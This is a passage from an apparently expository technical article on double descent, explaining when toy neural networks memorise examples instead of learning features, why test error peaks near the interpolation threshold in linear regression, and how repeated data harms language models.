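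Another replication of toy models suggests that the length of training is worth checking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested a network with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, where every feature should end up with its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82% did at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network had not finished learning them by step 1,500. Jermyn's networks should not have had exactly this problem if each update used the whole training set, as in the original experiments, but Henighan and colleagues also considered the number of updates important.

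The starting values of the biases are another possible explanation. When Hobbhahn repeated experiments from the 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, the results looked significantly different unless the biases started at zero.

Hobbhahn's replication of the 2023 experiment with a tenth as many features went more smoothly. He lowered the sparsity to 0.99, which kept the average at ten features per example. The arrows and hidden vectors were arranged very similarly to the originals, and the bump appeared at training sets a tenth of the size. Changing the random starting point did not move the bump.

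He then looked for the effect in other networks. MLPs with a ReLU on the hidden units also showed a bump in test loss, and the dimensionalities of examples and features changed in much the same way. With cross-entropy loss and no ReLU, the test loss had a clear second peak, and test accuracy roughly fell as the loss rose and rose as it fell. He concluded that double descent is fairly regular and should be expected in many settings. All of his variants were small networks trained on artificial sparse data, so his evidence supports that conclusion only for such networks.

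### When the network switches to features

Jermyn also asked what determines the size of training set at which networks learn generalising features. Henighan and colleagues suggested two possibilities.

One possible explanation for the switch from memorising examples to learning features is that the network can't store any more examples. Arranging a larger training set as a polygon requires larger weights, and weight decay limits how large they can get. If so, stronger weight decay should make the network switch at a smaller training set size, T.

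The other explanation was that the training set must contain each feature several times, in different combinations. A feature that occurs in only one example always appears with the same nine or so other features, and nothing in the training set separates it from them. If it occurs in two examples, it is usually the only feature they share. A feature appears T(1 − S) times on average, so under this explanation the switch should come at a T proportional to 1/(1 − S).

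Jermyn trained networks with different weight decays and recorded the largest dimensionality of any feature. This value jumps when a network switches to features, and the jump stayed at the same T for every weight decay. Jermyn then varied the sparsity and plotted the largest dimensionality against T(1 − S). Although the sparsities were very different, the jumps now lined up. The networks learned generalising features once each feature had appeared about ten times:

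T(1 − S) ≈ 10

For the original sparsity of 0.999, the rule predicts the switch at 10,000 examples. Henighan and colleagues saw it at 5,000, or five appearances per feature, and Jermyn's replication found it at 20,000, or twenty appearances. The rule is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two. At Hobbhahn's sparsity of 0.99, the rule predicts 1,000 examples, a tenth of the number for 0.999, which matches the shift he found.

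Weight decay can remove the bump without moving the switch because the two tests measured different things. The bump depends on how the network behaves on new examples while it is still memorising old ones, and large weights make that behaviour worse. Jermyn's test recorded the point at which the network switches from memorising examples to using features.

### Why ten appearances?

Two appearances are usually enough to distinguish a feature from the others that appear with it, so the need for different combinations does not by itself explain the number ten. With 1,000 training examples, each feature appears once on average. About 37% of the features never appear and another 37% appear once, but the remaining 26%, about 2,600 features, appear at least twice. The network has room for only five features and could represent five of these 2,600, yet neither group of researchers saw a pentagon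 of features with a training set of this size.

A possible answer is that the network chooses whichever option lowers the training loss more. The loss is an average over T examples, so rebuilding five of them perfectly lowers it by 5/T. Representing five features lowers it by about 5/n, because each feature contributes 1/n of the squared length. Rebuilding five examples therefore lowers the loss more only when T is smaller than n. This comparison ignores the false outputs that each option causes, and the fact that the network can store more than five examples if its weights are large enough. But it puts the switch at T = n, which is 10,000 for the original data, the same value the ten-appearances rule gives.

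The two rules agree there because an average example contains ten features. When n(1 − S) = 10, the conditions T(1 − S) = 10 and T = n are the same. Hobbhahn's data also have ten features per example, so his result fits both rules equally well. The rules give different values of T only if the number of features per example changes. For example, with 10,000 features and a sparsity of 0.99, each feature has appeared ten times after 1,000 examples, but the comparison of gains gives 10,000 examples.

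Jermyn's aligned curves favour the ten-appearances rule over T = n if n, the number of features, stayed the same while the sparsity varied. If n changed with the sparsity, the curves would fit both rules equally well. In a later experiment on repeated examples, Jermyn did change both, using 10,000 features at a sparsity of 0.999 and 1,000 at 0.99. A run with a hundred features per example would distinguish the two rules and take little compute.

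*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar theoretical comparison for image generators. It calculates the training loss of two simplified noise-removing networks, one that has learned the general pattern of the data and one that has memorised some number of the training examples. It uses the difference between the two losses as a criterion for when a trained network will memorise. The training algorithm may not find the option with the lower loss, so both this criterion and the comparison of 5/T with 5/n need testing against trained networks.

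### Where the rule fits less well

Jermyn warned that the ten-appearances rule may be incomplete. With more hidden dimensions, the curves for different sparsities overlapped less closely. Jermyn was also puzzled that the largest feature dimensionality declined again as the training set grew beyond the switch.

Chance differences in how often features appear may contribute to this decline. At T = 10,000, each of the 10,000 features appears ten times on average, but the five most common appear about 22 times or more. At T = 100,000, the five most common are only about a third above the average. Guo and colleagues found that a network too narrow to represent every feature tends to represent the more common ones, and that more common features also get a larger share of the hidden dimensions. If the same holds here, a few features would have a clear advantage just after the switch, and that advantage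 would fade as the training set grows and the frequencies even out. The features in the pentagon would also have appeared about twenty times at the switch, rather than ten. This explanation remains a guess, because Guo and colleagues derived the larger share only for mild differences in frequency and did not study finite training sets.

Chen and colleagues studied the toy model with limited data, but they examined a different change, from one arrangement of features to another. For a network with six features and two hidden dimensions, they asked which weights are most probable given a certain number of training examples. Arrangements with a lower loss tend to be more complex. A small training set favours a simpler arrangement, but accuracy matters more as the set grows. For one such change, their formula predicted a switch at about 600 examples. Each of their inputs contained only one feature,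 so a network could not store an example without also storing a feature.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a result that resembles the ten-appearances rule, but for networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With M possible numbers there are M² sums to learn, and the paper proves that a random selection of about M log M sums is enough to preserve the solutions that generalise to the rest. With that many sums, each number appears as the first term about log M times, so the number of appearances needed is small and grows very slowly with M. In the paper's experiments, test accuracy jumped from 0 to 1 near the predicted boundary. The toy model has 10,000 features, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, which is close to ten. At an average of 9.2 appearances, about one feature is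 still missing from the training set. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because a network with room for five features does not need examples of all 10,000.

The idea that the network runs out of room may also need re-examining. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can store each training image in its own column of weights, but they had to assume that the number of images, T, times the weight decay is smaller than the squared length of every image. For images of length 1 and a weight decay of 0.01, the proof covers fewer than 100 images. The limit arises because each image contributes only 1/T of the training loss, while the penalty for storing it stays the same.

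So weight decay limits how many examples their network can memorise in this way. Jermyn's networks may not have had this limit because they were trained with AdamW. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, which largely cancels the factor 1/T, and it applies weight decay separately. Repeating Jermyn's test with ordinary gradient descent would show whether the switch is independent of weight decay in general or only with AdamW.

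Zhang and colleagues also considered data with both large and small groups of images. The network learned general statistics for the large groups and stored the images in the small groups individually. In the toy data, by contrast, every feature is equally common, so all of them reach ten appearances at about the same T, and the switch shows up as a single event.

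## Why test error peaks between the two regimes

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, has an exact solution and can show the same kind of peak as the toy network. In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used it to trace the peak to a product of three quantities, then removed each one in turn from real data.

### The error of a linear fit

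Suppose there are T training examples with n inputs each. The table X has one row per example (in the formulas for the toy network, each example was a column), and Y lists the T targets. The fit has one coefficient per input, so n is also the number of parameters and the interpolation threshold is at T = n. Let β* be the coefficients that predict best on fresh data, and write

Y = Xβ* + E

Here E contains the residuals, the part of each target that even β* doesn't predict. A residual can come from random noise, an unrecorded input, or a curved relationship that no weighted sum can fit.

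With at least as many examples as inputs, least squares gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY = β* + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE

so the fitted coefficients are wrong only because of E. To find out how wrong, Schaeffer and colleagues split X into singular modes. Each mode r has a direction vᵣ in the space of inputs and a singular value σᵣ, which measures how far the training inputs spread along that direction. It also has a list uᵣ of T numbers, which gives each example's contribution to the spread. The error at a new input x_test is then

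Σᵣ (1/σᵣ)(x_test · vᵣ)(uᵣ · E)

With fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, because every update is a weighted sum of training inputs and so never moves the coefficients in a direction that the training inputs lack. The error of this fit contains the same sum, plus the term

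x_test · (Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X − I)β*

where I is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. This extra term is a bias. It comes from the directions that no training example has covered, about which the fit knows nothing. It can be large, but it can't blow up, whereas the sum can. For that to happen, a single mode must combine three things:

- 1/σᵣ is large if the training inputs barely vary along vᵣ, so that the fit has to estimate a slope from points that almost coincide.
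- x_test · vᵣ is large if the new input lies far out in that direction.
- uᵣ · E is large if the residuals happen to line up with the little variation there is, so that the fit mistakes them for a trend.

### A worked example

Take two inputs, true coefficients (1, 1), and three training examples that arrive one at a time. Their inputs are (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and their residuals are 0, 0.2 and 0, so their targets are 1, 1.3 and 1. The test input is (0, 1), for which the correct answer is 1.

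| Training examples | Fitted coefficients | Smallest non-zero σ | Prediction at (0, 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 0.07 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (1.10, 1.01) | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

The first example alone contains no information about the second input, so the fit gives that input a coefficient of zero, and the whole error is bias. The second example differs from the first by only 0.1 in the second input, but its target is 0.3 higher. Of that difference, 0.1 is real and 0.2 is residual. Because the fit must pass through both points, its slope for the second input is 0.3/0.1 = 3.

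In the formula, almost all of this error comes from the weak mode, where the three factors are 14.2, 0.999 and 0.141. Their product is 1.995, and the strong mode adds the remaining 0.005. A residual of 0.2 became an error of 2 because the fit extrapolated it to ten times the distance at which it occurred.

The third example covers the second input well, and the error falls almost to zero. The fit looks slightly better than it otherwise would because the third residual is zero. If that residual were also 0.2, the error would be about 0.21, still only a tenth of the peak.

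### Why weak directions appear near T = n

A single training input gives the data spread in only one direction. Every other direction has exactly zero spread, and the smallest-coefficients solution puts no weight on it. A second input probably points partly the same way as the first, so only part of its length adds spread in a new direction. Each further example leaves fewer directions with no spread. When T = n, the last example alone supplies the spread in the one remaining direction, and little of its length is likely to lie there. Once T exceeds n, further examples add to directions that already have spread, and the smallest spread grows.

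Schaeffer and colleagues cite the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, a result about large random tables, for the precise statement. For T examples with n independent random inputs of variance 1, it gives a smallest non-zero singular value near |√T − √n|, except very close to the threshold. With n = 100, that value is about 5 at 25 examples, 0.5 at 90 and 10 at 400. At 100 examples, it is typically around 0.1.

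Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, measured the same effect by comparing the training inputs with fresh ones along the weakest direction. With more examples than inputs, the spread of the training inputs was 0.7 times that of fresh inputs. At the threshold it was 0.006 times, and with fewer examples than inputs it was 1.9 times. They also derived the average test error for very large T and n:

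- For T > n, it is s² / (1 − n/T).
- For T < n, it is V(1 − T/n) + s² / (1 − T/n).

V is the part of the targets' variance that a linear fit could explain, and s² is the rest, which includes the noise and any nonlinear part of the relationship. If V is ten times s², the error starts at 1.1V with no examples and falls to 0.63V at T = 0.68n. It then grows without limit as T approaches n, and falls back to 0.63V only when T reaches 1.19n. A researcher who has 0.68n examples and collects more therefore gets a worse model unless the total reaches 1.19n.

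If s² is zero, there is no peak, and the error falls linearly to zero at T = n. The weak directions are still present, but there are no residuals for the fit to amplify.

### Removing one factor at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on three public datasets, which cover house prices in California, the progression of diabetes, and life expectancy by country. They also used one artificial dataset. Ordinary linear regression had a sharp peak in test error at T = n on all four. They then repeated the fits with one change at a time:

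- They set all singular values of the training inputs below a cut-off to zero, so that the fit ignored the weak directions.
- They projected the test inputs onto the leading singular directions of the training inputs, so that no test input reached far along a weak one.
- They fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every target with that model's prediction, which left no residuals.

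They report that each change on its own prevented double descent on every dataset. *Double Descent Demystified*, a web version of the tutorial on ICLR Blogposts, reports only that after either of the first two changes, the peak shrank or disappeared depending on the setting.

The two-input example behaves the same way. Deleting the weak mode reduces the error after two examples from 2 to 0.94. At the test input (1, 0.05), which lies between the two training inputs, the error is only 0.1. Without the residual of 0.2, the fit is exact.

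The formula can also be used to increase test error deliberately, which is further evidence that it describes the right mechanism. Moving test inputs along the weakest direction greatly increased their error. In another experiment, reported in the web version of the tutorial, changing the training residuals to line up with the weakest mode raised the test loss by a factor of between ten and a thousand without changing the training loss.

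This does not explain how well a model performs far from the peak. On the life-expectancy data, test error stayed high with fewer training examples than inputs, even away from the threshold. The bias term caused this, because the prediction depended on directions that the training examples did not cover.

### The toy model's peak without label noise

The toy network's targets are its own inputs, so they contain no noise. Double descent occurred anyway, which Henighan and colleagues attributed to lossy compression. Two hidden dimensions cannot preserve all the information in ten thousand features, so some reconstruction error is unavoidable, and this error acts as noise.

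Schaeffer and colleagues gave a more general answer. E can be any error that the best model of the given type cannot remove, so it need not be random. Rocks and Mehta's calculations support this for regression. They found that without label noise, the test error can diverge at the threshold only if the model is biased, which includes the case where it cannot express the true relationship. In one demonstration, they fitted a linear model to noise-free targets that followed a tanh curve, and it still overfitted at T = n, though it did not when the noise-free targets were linear. The test error of Trefethen's polynomials also peaked on a noise-free tanh curve.

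The two explanations of the toy model are compatible, since compression is one way to produce such a residual, and the residual it produces is very large. A two-dimensional network that has learned five features, and outputs the average value of the rest, still misses more than 99.8% of the squared length of a typical example. Under the definition used in the regression, nearly all of each training target is therefore residual. A network that stores its examples at the corners of a polygon fits that residual exactly.

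The rest of the linear argument applies less well to the toy network. The tutorial extends it to certain infinitely wide networks, which behave like linear regression on a fixed set of features. Rocks and Mehta extend it to two-layer networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. In those networks, the weak direction lies in the space of hidden features, and the peak moves to where the number of trained parameters equals T. But the toy network has only two hidden dimensions, and training changes how it represents every input. Rocks and Mehta acknowledge that their analysis does not cover such changes and that it assumes the loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

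The linear count also gives the wrong location for the peak. A linear regression from 10,000 inputs to the same 10,000 outputs would have its threshold at T = 10,000, but it would have no peak there, because a linear map can copy the input exactly and leave no residual. The network can store dozens of examples, whereas counting parameters suggests a threshold at three, since there are 30,000 parameters (20,000 weights and 10,000 biases) and each example supplies 10,000 targets. The parameter count is too low because the ReLU's input for an absent feature only has to be zero or less, which is a much weaker constraint than matching an exact target.

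A linear version of the toy model could not produce the bump either. Without the ReLU and the biases, the best W for any training set makes WᵀW a projection onto two directions. A projection's error is never longer than the input, so the test loss could not exceed 1. The bump rises above 1 in both the original experiment and Jermyn's replication, so the nonlinear parts must be involved.

When T is small, the examples are almost perpendicular to one another, so X has no small singular values. But the bottleneck squeezes the examples into a plane, which creates something close to a weak direction inside the network. With a hundred examples in a polygon, neighbouring hidden vectors differ by only about 6% of their length, yet the network must produce completely different outputs for them. This requires steep slopes, as it did for the training inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1).

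In the exact solution for perpendicular examples, the slope is λ², where λ is the distance of the corners from the centre. If a new input lies in the same direction as a stored example but 10% further out, the network multiplies the stored values by 1 + 0.1λ². This factor is 5.6 for thirty examples and about 52 for a hundred. So the linear account gives a good idea of why a network that can barely store its examples makes large errors on new ones. It does not predict the T at which the bump in test error begins, or the bump's height.

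### Are stored examples and learned features opposites?

Henighan and colleagues tentatively theorised from the polygons that networks overfit when they use data-point features instead of generalising features. They called this theory naive and expected it to be too simple. In their tutorial, Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the contrast between the two kinds of feature. In the 2023 version they suggested only that the terms could be more precise, but in the web version they called the dichotomy "incorrect".

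The reason lies in the two formulas for the regression coefficients. With few examples, the solution uses the Gram matrix XXᵀ, a T × T table of how similar the training examples are to each other. With many examples, it uses the second-moment matrix XᵀX, an n × n table of how strongly the inputs vary together. Both tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, the squares σᵣ², although the first resembles a memory of examples and the second resembles knowledge of features. The fit is therefore equally fragile whichever table is used to describe it. In the worked example with two training inputs, the eigenvalues are 2.005 and 0.005 for either table.

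For linear models the point can be made even more strongly. Once there is a small penalty γ on the size of the coefficients, the identity

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹ = (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹Xᵀ

holds for every T. Each such model is at once a weighted sum over stored examples and a list of feature coefficients, and nothing switches at the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues add that models built from stored examples can generalise, and very often do. Three of their four datasets had low test error with fewer examples than inputs.

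However, the identity does not carry over to the toy network. A linear fit can use every direction in the data, so the two descriptions never conflict. The toy network has only two hidden dimensions. Arranging five features in a pentagon and arranging thirty examples in a polygon require different weights, which compute different functions, and the shared eigenvalues do not determine which set of weights training will reach. The distinction between storing features and storing examples still holds as a claim about what the hidden directions represent, but it does not imply that a network that stores examples must fail on new data.

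A commenter in an online discussion of the paper also questioned whether the polygon solution should be called memorisation at all. The training data could be explained by n sparse features, or by T sparse features that each occur in exactly one example. The network has no information showing that the first explanation is true. When T is smaller than n, the second explains the data equally well with fewer features. For instance, thirty examples contain about 300 different features, but thirty directions are enough to describe those examples.

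The commenter conceded that the polygon solution looks suspicious, because what the network learns from one example doesn't help it with the others. But with so few examples, hardly any feature occurs twice, so even a network that had found the true features could transfer little between them.

Chris Olah answered that the experiment does separate the two hypotheses, because only the solution with real features gets a lower test loss than chance. He agreed that the example-based hypothesis is reasonable given the network's training data when T is below n, and that other sources of data could look the same in a small sample but reward a different solution. He said that which case is more relevant depends on what natural data are like. He guessed that language contains an enormous number of very rare features, such as particular people, restaurants and street corners, many of them present in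 fewer than one in ten million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Olah is right about the toy data, although the margin is tiny. But the commenter's argument better explains why the network behaves as it does. It also predicts roughly where the change happens, since the example-based description stops being shorter at T = n.

### Two separate peaks

In linear regression, the number of parameters equals the number of inputs n, so the threshold T = n could refer to either. A nonlinear network has many more parameters than inputs. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) showed that the test loss of such a network can peak twice as the training set grows, once when T equals n and again when T is near the number of parameters P. The paper calls these the linear and the nonlinear peak.

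They calculated the effect for a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, and confirmed it in fully trained networks with three layers of weights and 196 inputs. The trained networks had to imitate a randomly chosen network from noisy labels. Both peaks were visible together only with very strong noise, such as noise with five times the variance of the signal.

The linear peak comes entirely from fitting label noise and disappears when the labels are clean. The nonlinear peak comes partly from the random starting weights, because the output is very sensitive to them near T = P, so it remains without noise. Averaging the predictions of ten networks with different starting weights reduced the nonlinear peak but barely changed the linear one.

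The relative size of the two peaks depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside the network. The linear peak was strong with tanh, which is nearly a straight line for small inputs, and much weaker with ReLU. The nonlinear part of the activation acts like extra random variation in the features, which adds variance in the weak directions at T = n. It cannot do this at T = P, because the variance in its own weakest direction shrinks to zero there.

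The nonlinear peak also appears later in training. Gradient descent learns a mode in a time proportional to 1/σᵣ², so it learns the weakest modes last. In the two-input example, the weak mode takes about 400 times as long as the strong one. Stopping early leaves the second coefficient near zero, where it adds little test error. This is probably much of the reason early stopping mostly removes double descent.

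The toy model's bump resembles the nonlinear peak more than the linear one, because the labels are clean, longer training makes the bump larger, and strong weight decay removes it. It is not at T = P, but the exact position of the peak is unreliable for trained networks in general. On CIFAR-10 photographs, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the nonlinear peak grew less than proportionally with P, and that a broad region of overfitting replaced the single linear peak.

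### Tuned regularisation

If dividing by small singular values causes the peak, a method that limits the division should remove it. Ridge regression does this by adding γ‖β‖² to the loss, where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This replaces each factor 1/σᵣ with σᵣ / (σᵣ² + γ), which stays bounded however small σᵣ becomes. With γ = 0.1, the factor for the weak mode in the worked example falls from 14.2 to 0.67. The errors after one, two and three examples become 1, 0.81 and 0.08. The error now falls with each new example, though the final error is slightly higher than the 0.01 reached without ridge.

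Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that this works in general under certain conditions. The inputs must be Gaussian and vary equally in all directions, the true relationship must be linear, and the noise must have the same variance s² everywhere. The best penalty is then

γ = n s² / ‖β*‖²

for every T, and with this penalty the expected test error never rises when an example is added. In their illustration, with 500 inputs, s = 0.5 and coefficients of total length 1, the best γ is 125. A larger penalty than the best one also gives an error that never rises. They proved a similar result for model size, using models that see the data only through a random projection. With the best penalty for each size, a larger model is never worse on average.

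The proof relies on the inputs having no preferred directions. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that tuned ridge regression also never gets worse with more data for other Gaussian inputs, and numerical checks supported this. However, they constructed a case with non-Gaussian inputs, and noise that is stronger for some inputs than for others, in which more data raises test error over some range even with the best penalty. In experiments, tuned penalties removed the peak from random-feature classifiers and image networks.

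d'Ascoli and colleagues, by contrast, found that regularisation barely affected the linear peak. The results may not conflict, because they used fixed penalties instead of searching for the best one. The best penalty grows with the noise. At their noise level, the formula above would call for twenty times as much as in the illustration by Nakkiran and colleagues.

### How to count parameters

When test error is plotted against model size, the horizontal axis also may not measure the same thing throughout. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on methods other than neural networks. They found that in each experiment the second descent began exactly where the way of adding parameters changed.

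Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average of each leaf. The original experiment added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, after which the only way to add parameters was to average several full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of trees, test error either followed the classical U or fell and levelled off as the leaves increased, while adding trees with the number of leaves fixed never increased it. The double descent curve comes from joining these two curves. By switching from leaves to trees earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

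In linear regression the change is harder to notice. The original experiment kept adding random features to a regression with 10,000 examples. Up to 10,000 features, each one adds a coefficient that the data determine. Beyond that, the data still determine only 10,000 combinations of coefficients. Curth and colleagues proved that the solution with the smallest coefficients is equivalent to summarising all the features in as many combined features as there are training examples, without using the targets, and then running an ordinary regression on those. Extra features improve the summary but do not add coefficients to that regression. When they varied the number of combined features and the number of extra features separately, the position of the peak again depended on where they switched from increasing one to increasing the other. Switching several times gave several peaks, some of them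 in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

Curth and colleagues proposed a better measure of model size. All these models predict a weighted sum of the training targets, Σᵢ sᵢ(x)yᵢ, where the weights sᵢ(x) depend on the input x. The effective number of parameters is the number of training examples, T, times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. For a method that averages the k nearest training examples, this is T/k. On test inputs, the effective number of parameters rose up to the threshold and fell after it, and plotting test error against it turned the double descent curves into U-shaped ones.

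In the worked example, the regression always has two coefficients, but its effective number of parameters at the test input (0, 1) is 0 after one training example, 400 after two and 3 after three. It reaches 400 because the second coefficient is then 10y₂ − 10y₁. In terms of the singular modes, the sum of the squared weights equals Σᵣ (x · vᵣ)²/σᵣ², so the measure combines two of Schaeffer and colleagues' three factors and leaves out only the residuals. The two accounts describe the same mechanism, and Curth and colleagues present their work as complementary to the earlier theory.

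The distinction between training and test inputs also helps to explain why statisticians did not come across the second descent more often. Much of the older theory dealt with how well a model predicts new noisy targets at the same inputs used in training. Any model that fits its training data exactly repeats the old targets at those inputs, so adding parameters beyond the threshold cannot reduce this error.

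A rival measure, effective dimensionality, counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine well. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that it accounts for almost all of the variation in test error among networks with near-zero training loss. Whether it also explains double descent in linear regression is still disputed. Curth and colleagues argue that it cannot, because effective dimensionality does not fall once there are more parameters than examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the explanation holds for both linear models and neural networks, because extra parameters spread the signal across more of them and leave each one less determined.

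Curth and colleagues deliberately left out neural networks. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the measure to neural networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*. They treated each small training step as linear and added up the steps, which again expresses a prediction as a weighted sum of training targets. They repeated an experiment with networks of increasing width that distinguish cats from dogs, and found that double descent coincided with a measurable gap between the effective number of parameters on training inputs and on test inputs. The method needs gradients for every training and test example at every step, so it is practical only for fairly small networks.

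Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, describe double descent as occurring when researchers measure complexity by the number of parameters. That is fair for curves that plot test error against model size, but it does not cover the main experiment of Henighan and colleagues, who kept the network at 30,000 parameters and changed only the number of training examples.

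## What repeated examples do

In the main toy experiments, the training set had no repeated examples. Real collections of text contain many copies, such as licence terms that appear on thousands of web pages, and developers also repeat good text when they run short of it. When Henighan and colleagues shared a draft of their paper, they suggested testing how repeated examples affect the toy network, and Jermyn ran the experiment.

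### A repeated example takes the place of a feature

Jermyn used a training set of T = 30,000 examples, large enough for a network with two hidden dimensions to learn a pentagon of five features. Including one example two or three times changed nothing. When the same example occurred five times, making up one part in 6,000 of the training set, the network stored it alongside four features and dropped the fifth. When several different examples were repeated, each displaced a feature, and when there were more than five, the network stored five of them and no features.

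Jermyn estimated how many copies this takes by comparing how much each option lowers the total loss over the training set. Suppose that rebuilding one feature in one example lowers that loss by A.

- A feature occurs in T(1 − S) examples, so learning it saves AT(1 − S).
- An example contains n(1 − S) features on average, so storing an example that occurs R times saves RAn(1 − S).

Storing the example saves more when R > T/n. The sparsity S cancels out. With R = 1, the condition becomes T < n, the same as in the earlier comparison between storing five examples and representing five features.

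The estimate ignores constant factors, so Jermyn measured the constant. The networks had one repeated example each, with either 10,000 features or 1,000 less sparse ones. Jermyn counted the example as memorised if its dimensionality was among the top 0.1% in the training set. When T/n was large, the boundary between memorised and not memorised followed

R = 0.4 T/n

The data were noisy, perhaps partly because networks with two hidden dimensions are hard to train. A constant below 1 is plausible because the network can reconstruct a stored example more accurately than a feature.

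The rule fails when T/n is small, where the networks needed more than T/n copies. At T = 30,000, for example, T/n is 3 and the fitted line gives 1.2 copies, but two or three copies had no effect. Chance differences between features may be part of the reason. At this T, a feature occurs 30 times on average, but the five most common features occur about 50 times or more. Learning one of these saves about 1.7 times as much as learning an average feature, which raises the estimate from three copies to five. This advantage shrinks as T grows, but it is too small to explain the whole difference from a constant of 0.4.

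Some networks close to the boundary stored the repeated example during training and later dropped it. In training sets without copies, some networks at T = 10,000 instead briefly learned generalising features and lost them by the end of training.

Jermyn's results also imply that copies should do the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats, if they always make up the same share of the training set. Suppose the set has a million examples with 10,000 features, and copies make up a tenth of it. Under the rule, the network ignores the repetition when each repeated example has fewer than about 40 copies. Between 40 and 20,000 copies each, the set contains at least five different repeated examples, enough to displace all five features. Above 20,000, it contains fewer than five, so features should return one at a time. This is still a prediction for the toy network, because Jermyn did not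 hold the share fixed.

### Repeated text in language models

In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, several of whom later worked on the toy model, had already found that repetition harms language models most in a middle range. They trained transformers on data in which 90% of the tokens came from text that occurred once and 10% came from a small subset repeated many times. When the subset was 0.1% of the size of the training set and was repeated about 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did nearly as badly on new text as one with 340 million.

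They suspected that the model can memorise a subset of this size, but only by using a large part of its capacity. A much larger subset, repeated a few times, is too big to memorise, while a tiny one uses little capacity however often it is repeated.

Repeated examples did the most damage to copying, the ability to continue a passage that has already appeared in the same text. Transformers copy using induction heads, which are a type of attention head. An attention head is a component that, at each token, retrieves information from some earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story introduces a character called Marlow Finch, an induction head can predict "Finch" the next time "Marlow" appears, even if the name never occurred in training.

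An induction head is useful for almost any text, so losing one resembles losing a generalising feature in the toy network. Hernandez and colleagues offered this only as a possible mechanism. They showed that repetition damages induction heads, but not that memorised passages occupy the same part of the network.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the test with more realistic amounts of training. The earlier study gave every model the same number of tokens, so its small models trained on far more tokens per parameter than its large ones. Chudnovsky and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, and also tried amounts from a quarter of that to four times that. They trained six models, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters, on educational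 web pages from which others had already removed duplicates.

The experiments kept repeated data at 10% of the training tokens and varied only how many times each repeated token was seen. The 34-million-parameter model, for example, trained on 680 million tokens, of which 68 million came from the repeated pool. That pool could be 6.8 million different tokens seen ten times each, or 68,000 seen a thousand times each. None of the test documents appeared in the training data.

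In every series of runs, test loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count. The maximum was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of the same model trained without repeats. The peaks were often broad, and in some series the loss fell only slightly at the highest repeat counts.

A few percent matters because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. From six runs without repeats, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted

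L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^−0.317

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. According to this formula, using a third less compute raises the part of the loss above 2.365 by only about 14%. At its worst repeat count, the largest model had the loss that the formula gives for 67% of its actual compute, so the repetition wasted a third of the training. The smaller models lost between 19% and 26%. These percentages are rough, because the formula has three constants fitted to six points and each combination of settings had a single run. Chudnovsky and colleagues regard the peak as the robust finding.

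### How the peak moves with model size

Writing N for the number of parameters, they fitted the worst repeat count as

R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

The exponent is negative, so the number of repeats at which a model does worst falls as the model gets larger. The smallest model did worst at about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the largest at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. For 800 million parameters, the formula gives 66 repeats. Hernandez and colleagues found about 100 at that size, which is fairly close given that the formula extrapolates beyond the measured range and their model trained on many more tokens per parameter.

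The exponent depends on which parameters are counted. N includes the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back, which make up about 85% of the smallest model and half of the largest. The remaining parameters grow 34-fold across the six models, while N grows tenfold. The exponent would be about −0.6 if measured against only these remaining parameters.

The worst pool size grows as N^1.84, where N is the number of parameters, or as C^0.93, where C is compute. According to the paper's abstract, the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but an exponent of 0.93 means it grows slightly slower. It does grow faster than the number of training tokens, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. At about 60 billion parameters, the formula gives a worst repeat count of 1, which means no repetition.

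Chudnovsky and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their interpretation of the growing pool as a sign of growing memorisation capacity. The worst repeat count hardly changed when they trained a model for longer. With the repeated share and repeat count fixed, four times as much training means a pool four times as large. If the peak marked how much text a model can memorise, the worst pool would have stayed the same size and the worst repeat count would have risen fourfold. A capacity that grew nearly as the square of N would also be surprising, since small transformers store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

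### Linear regression with copies

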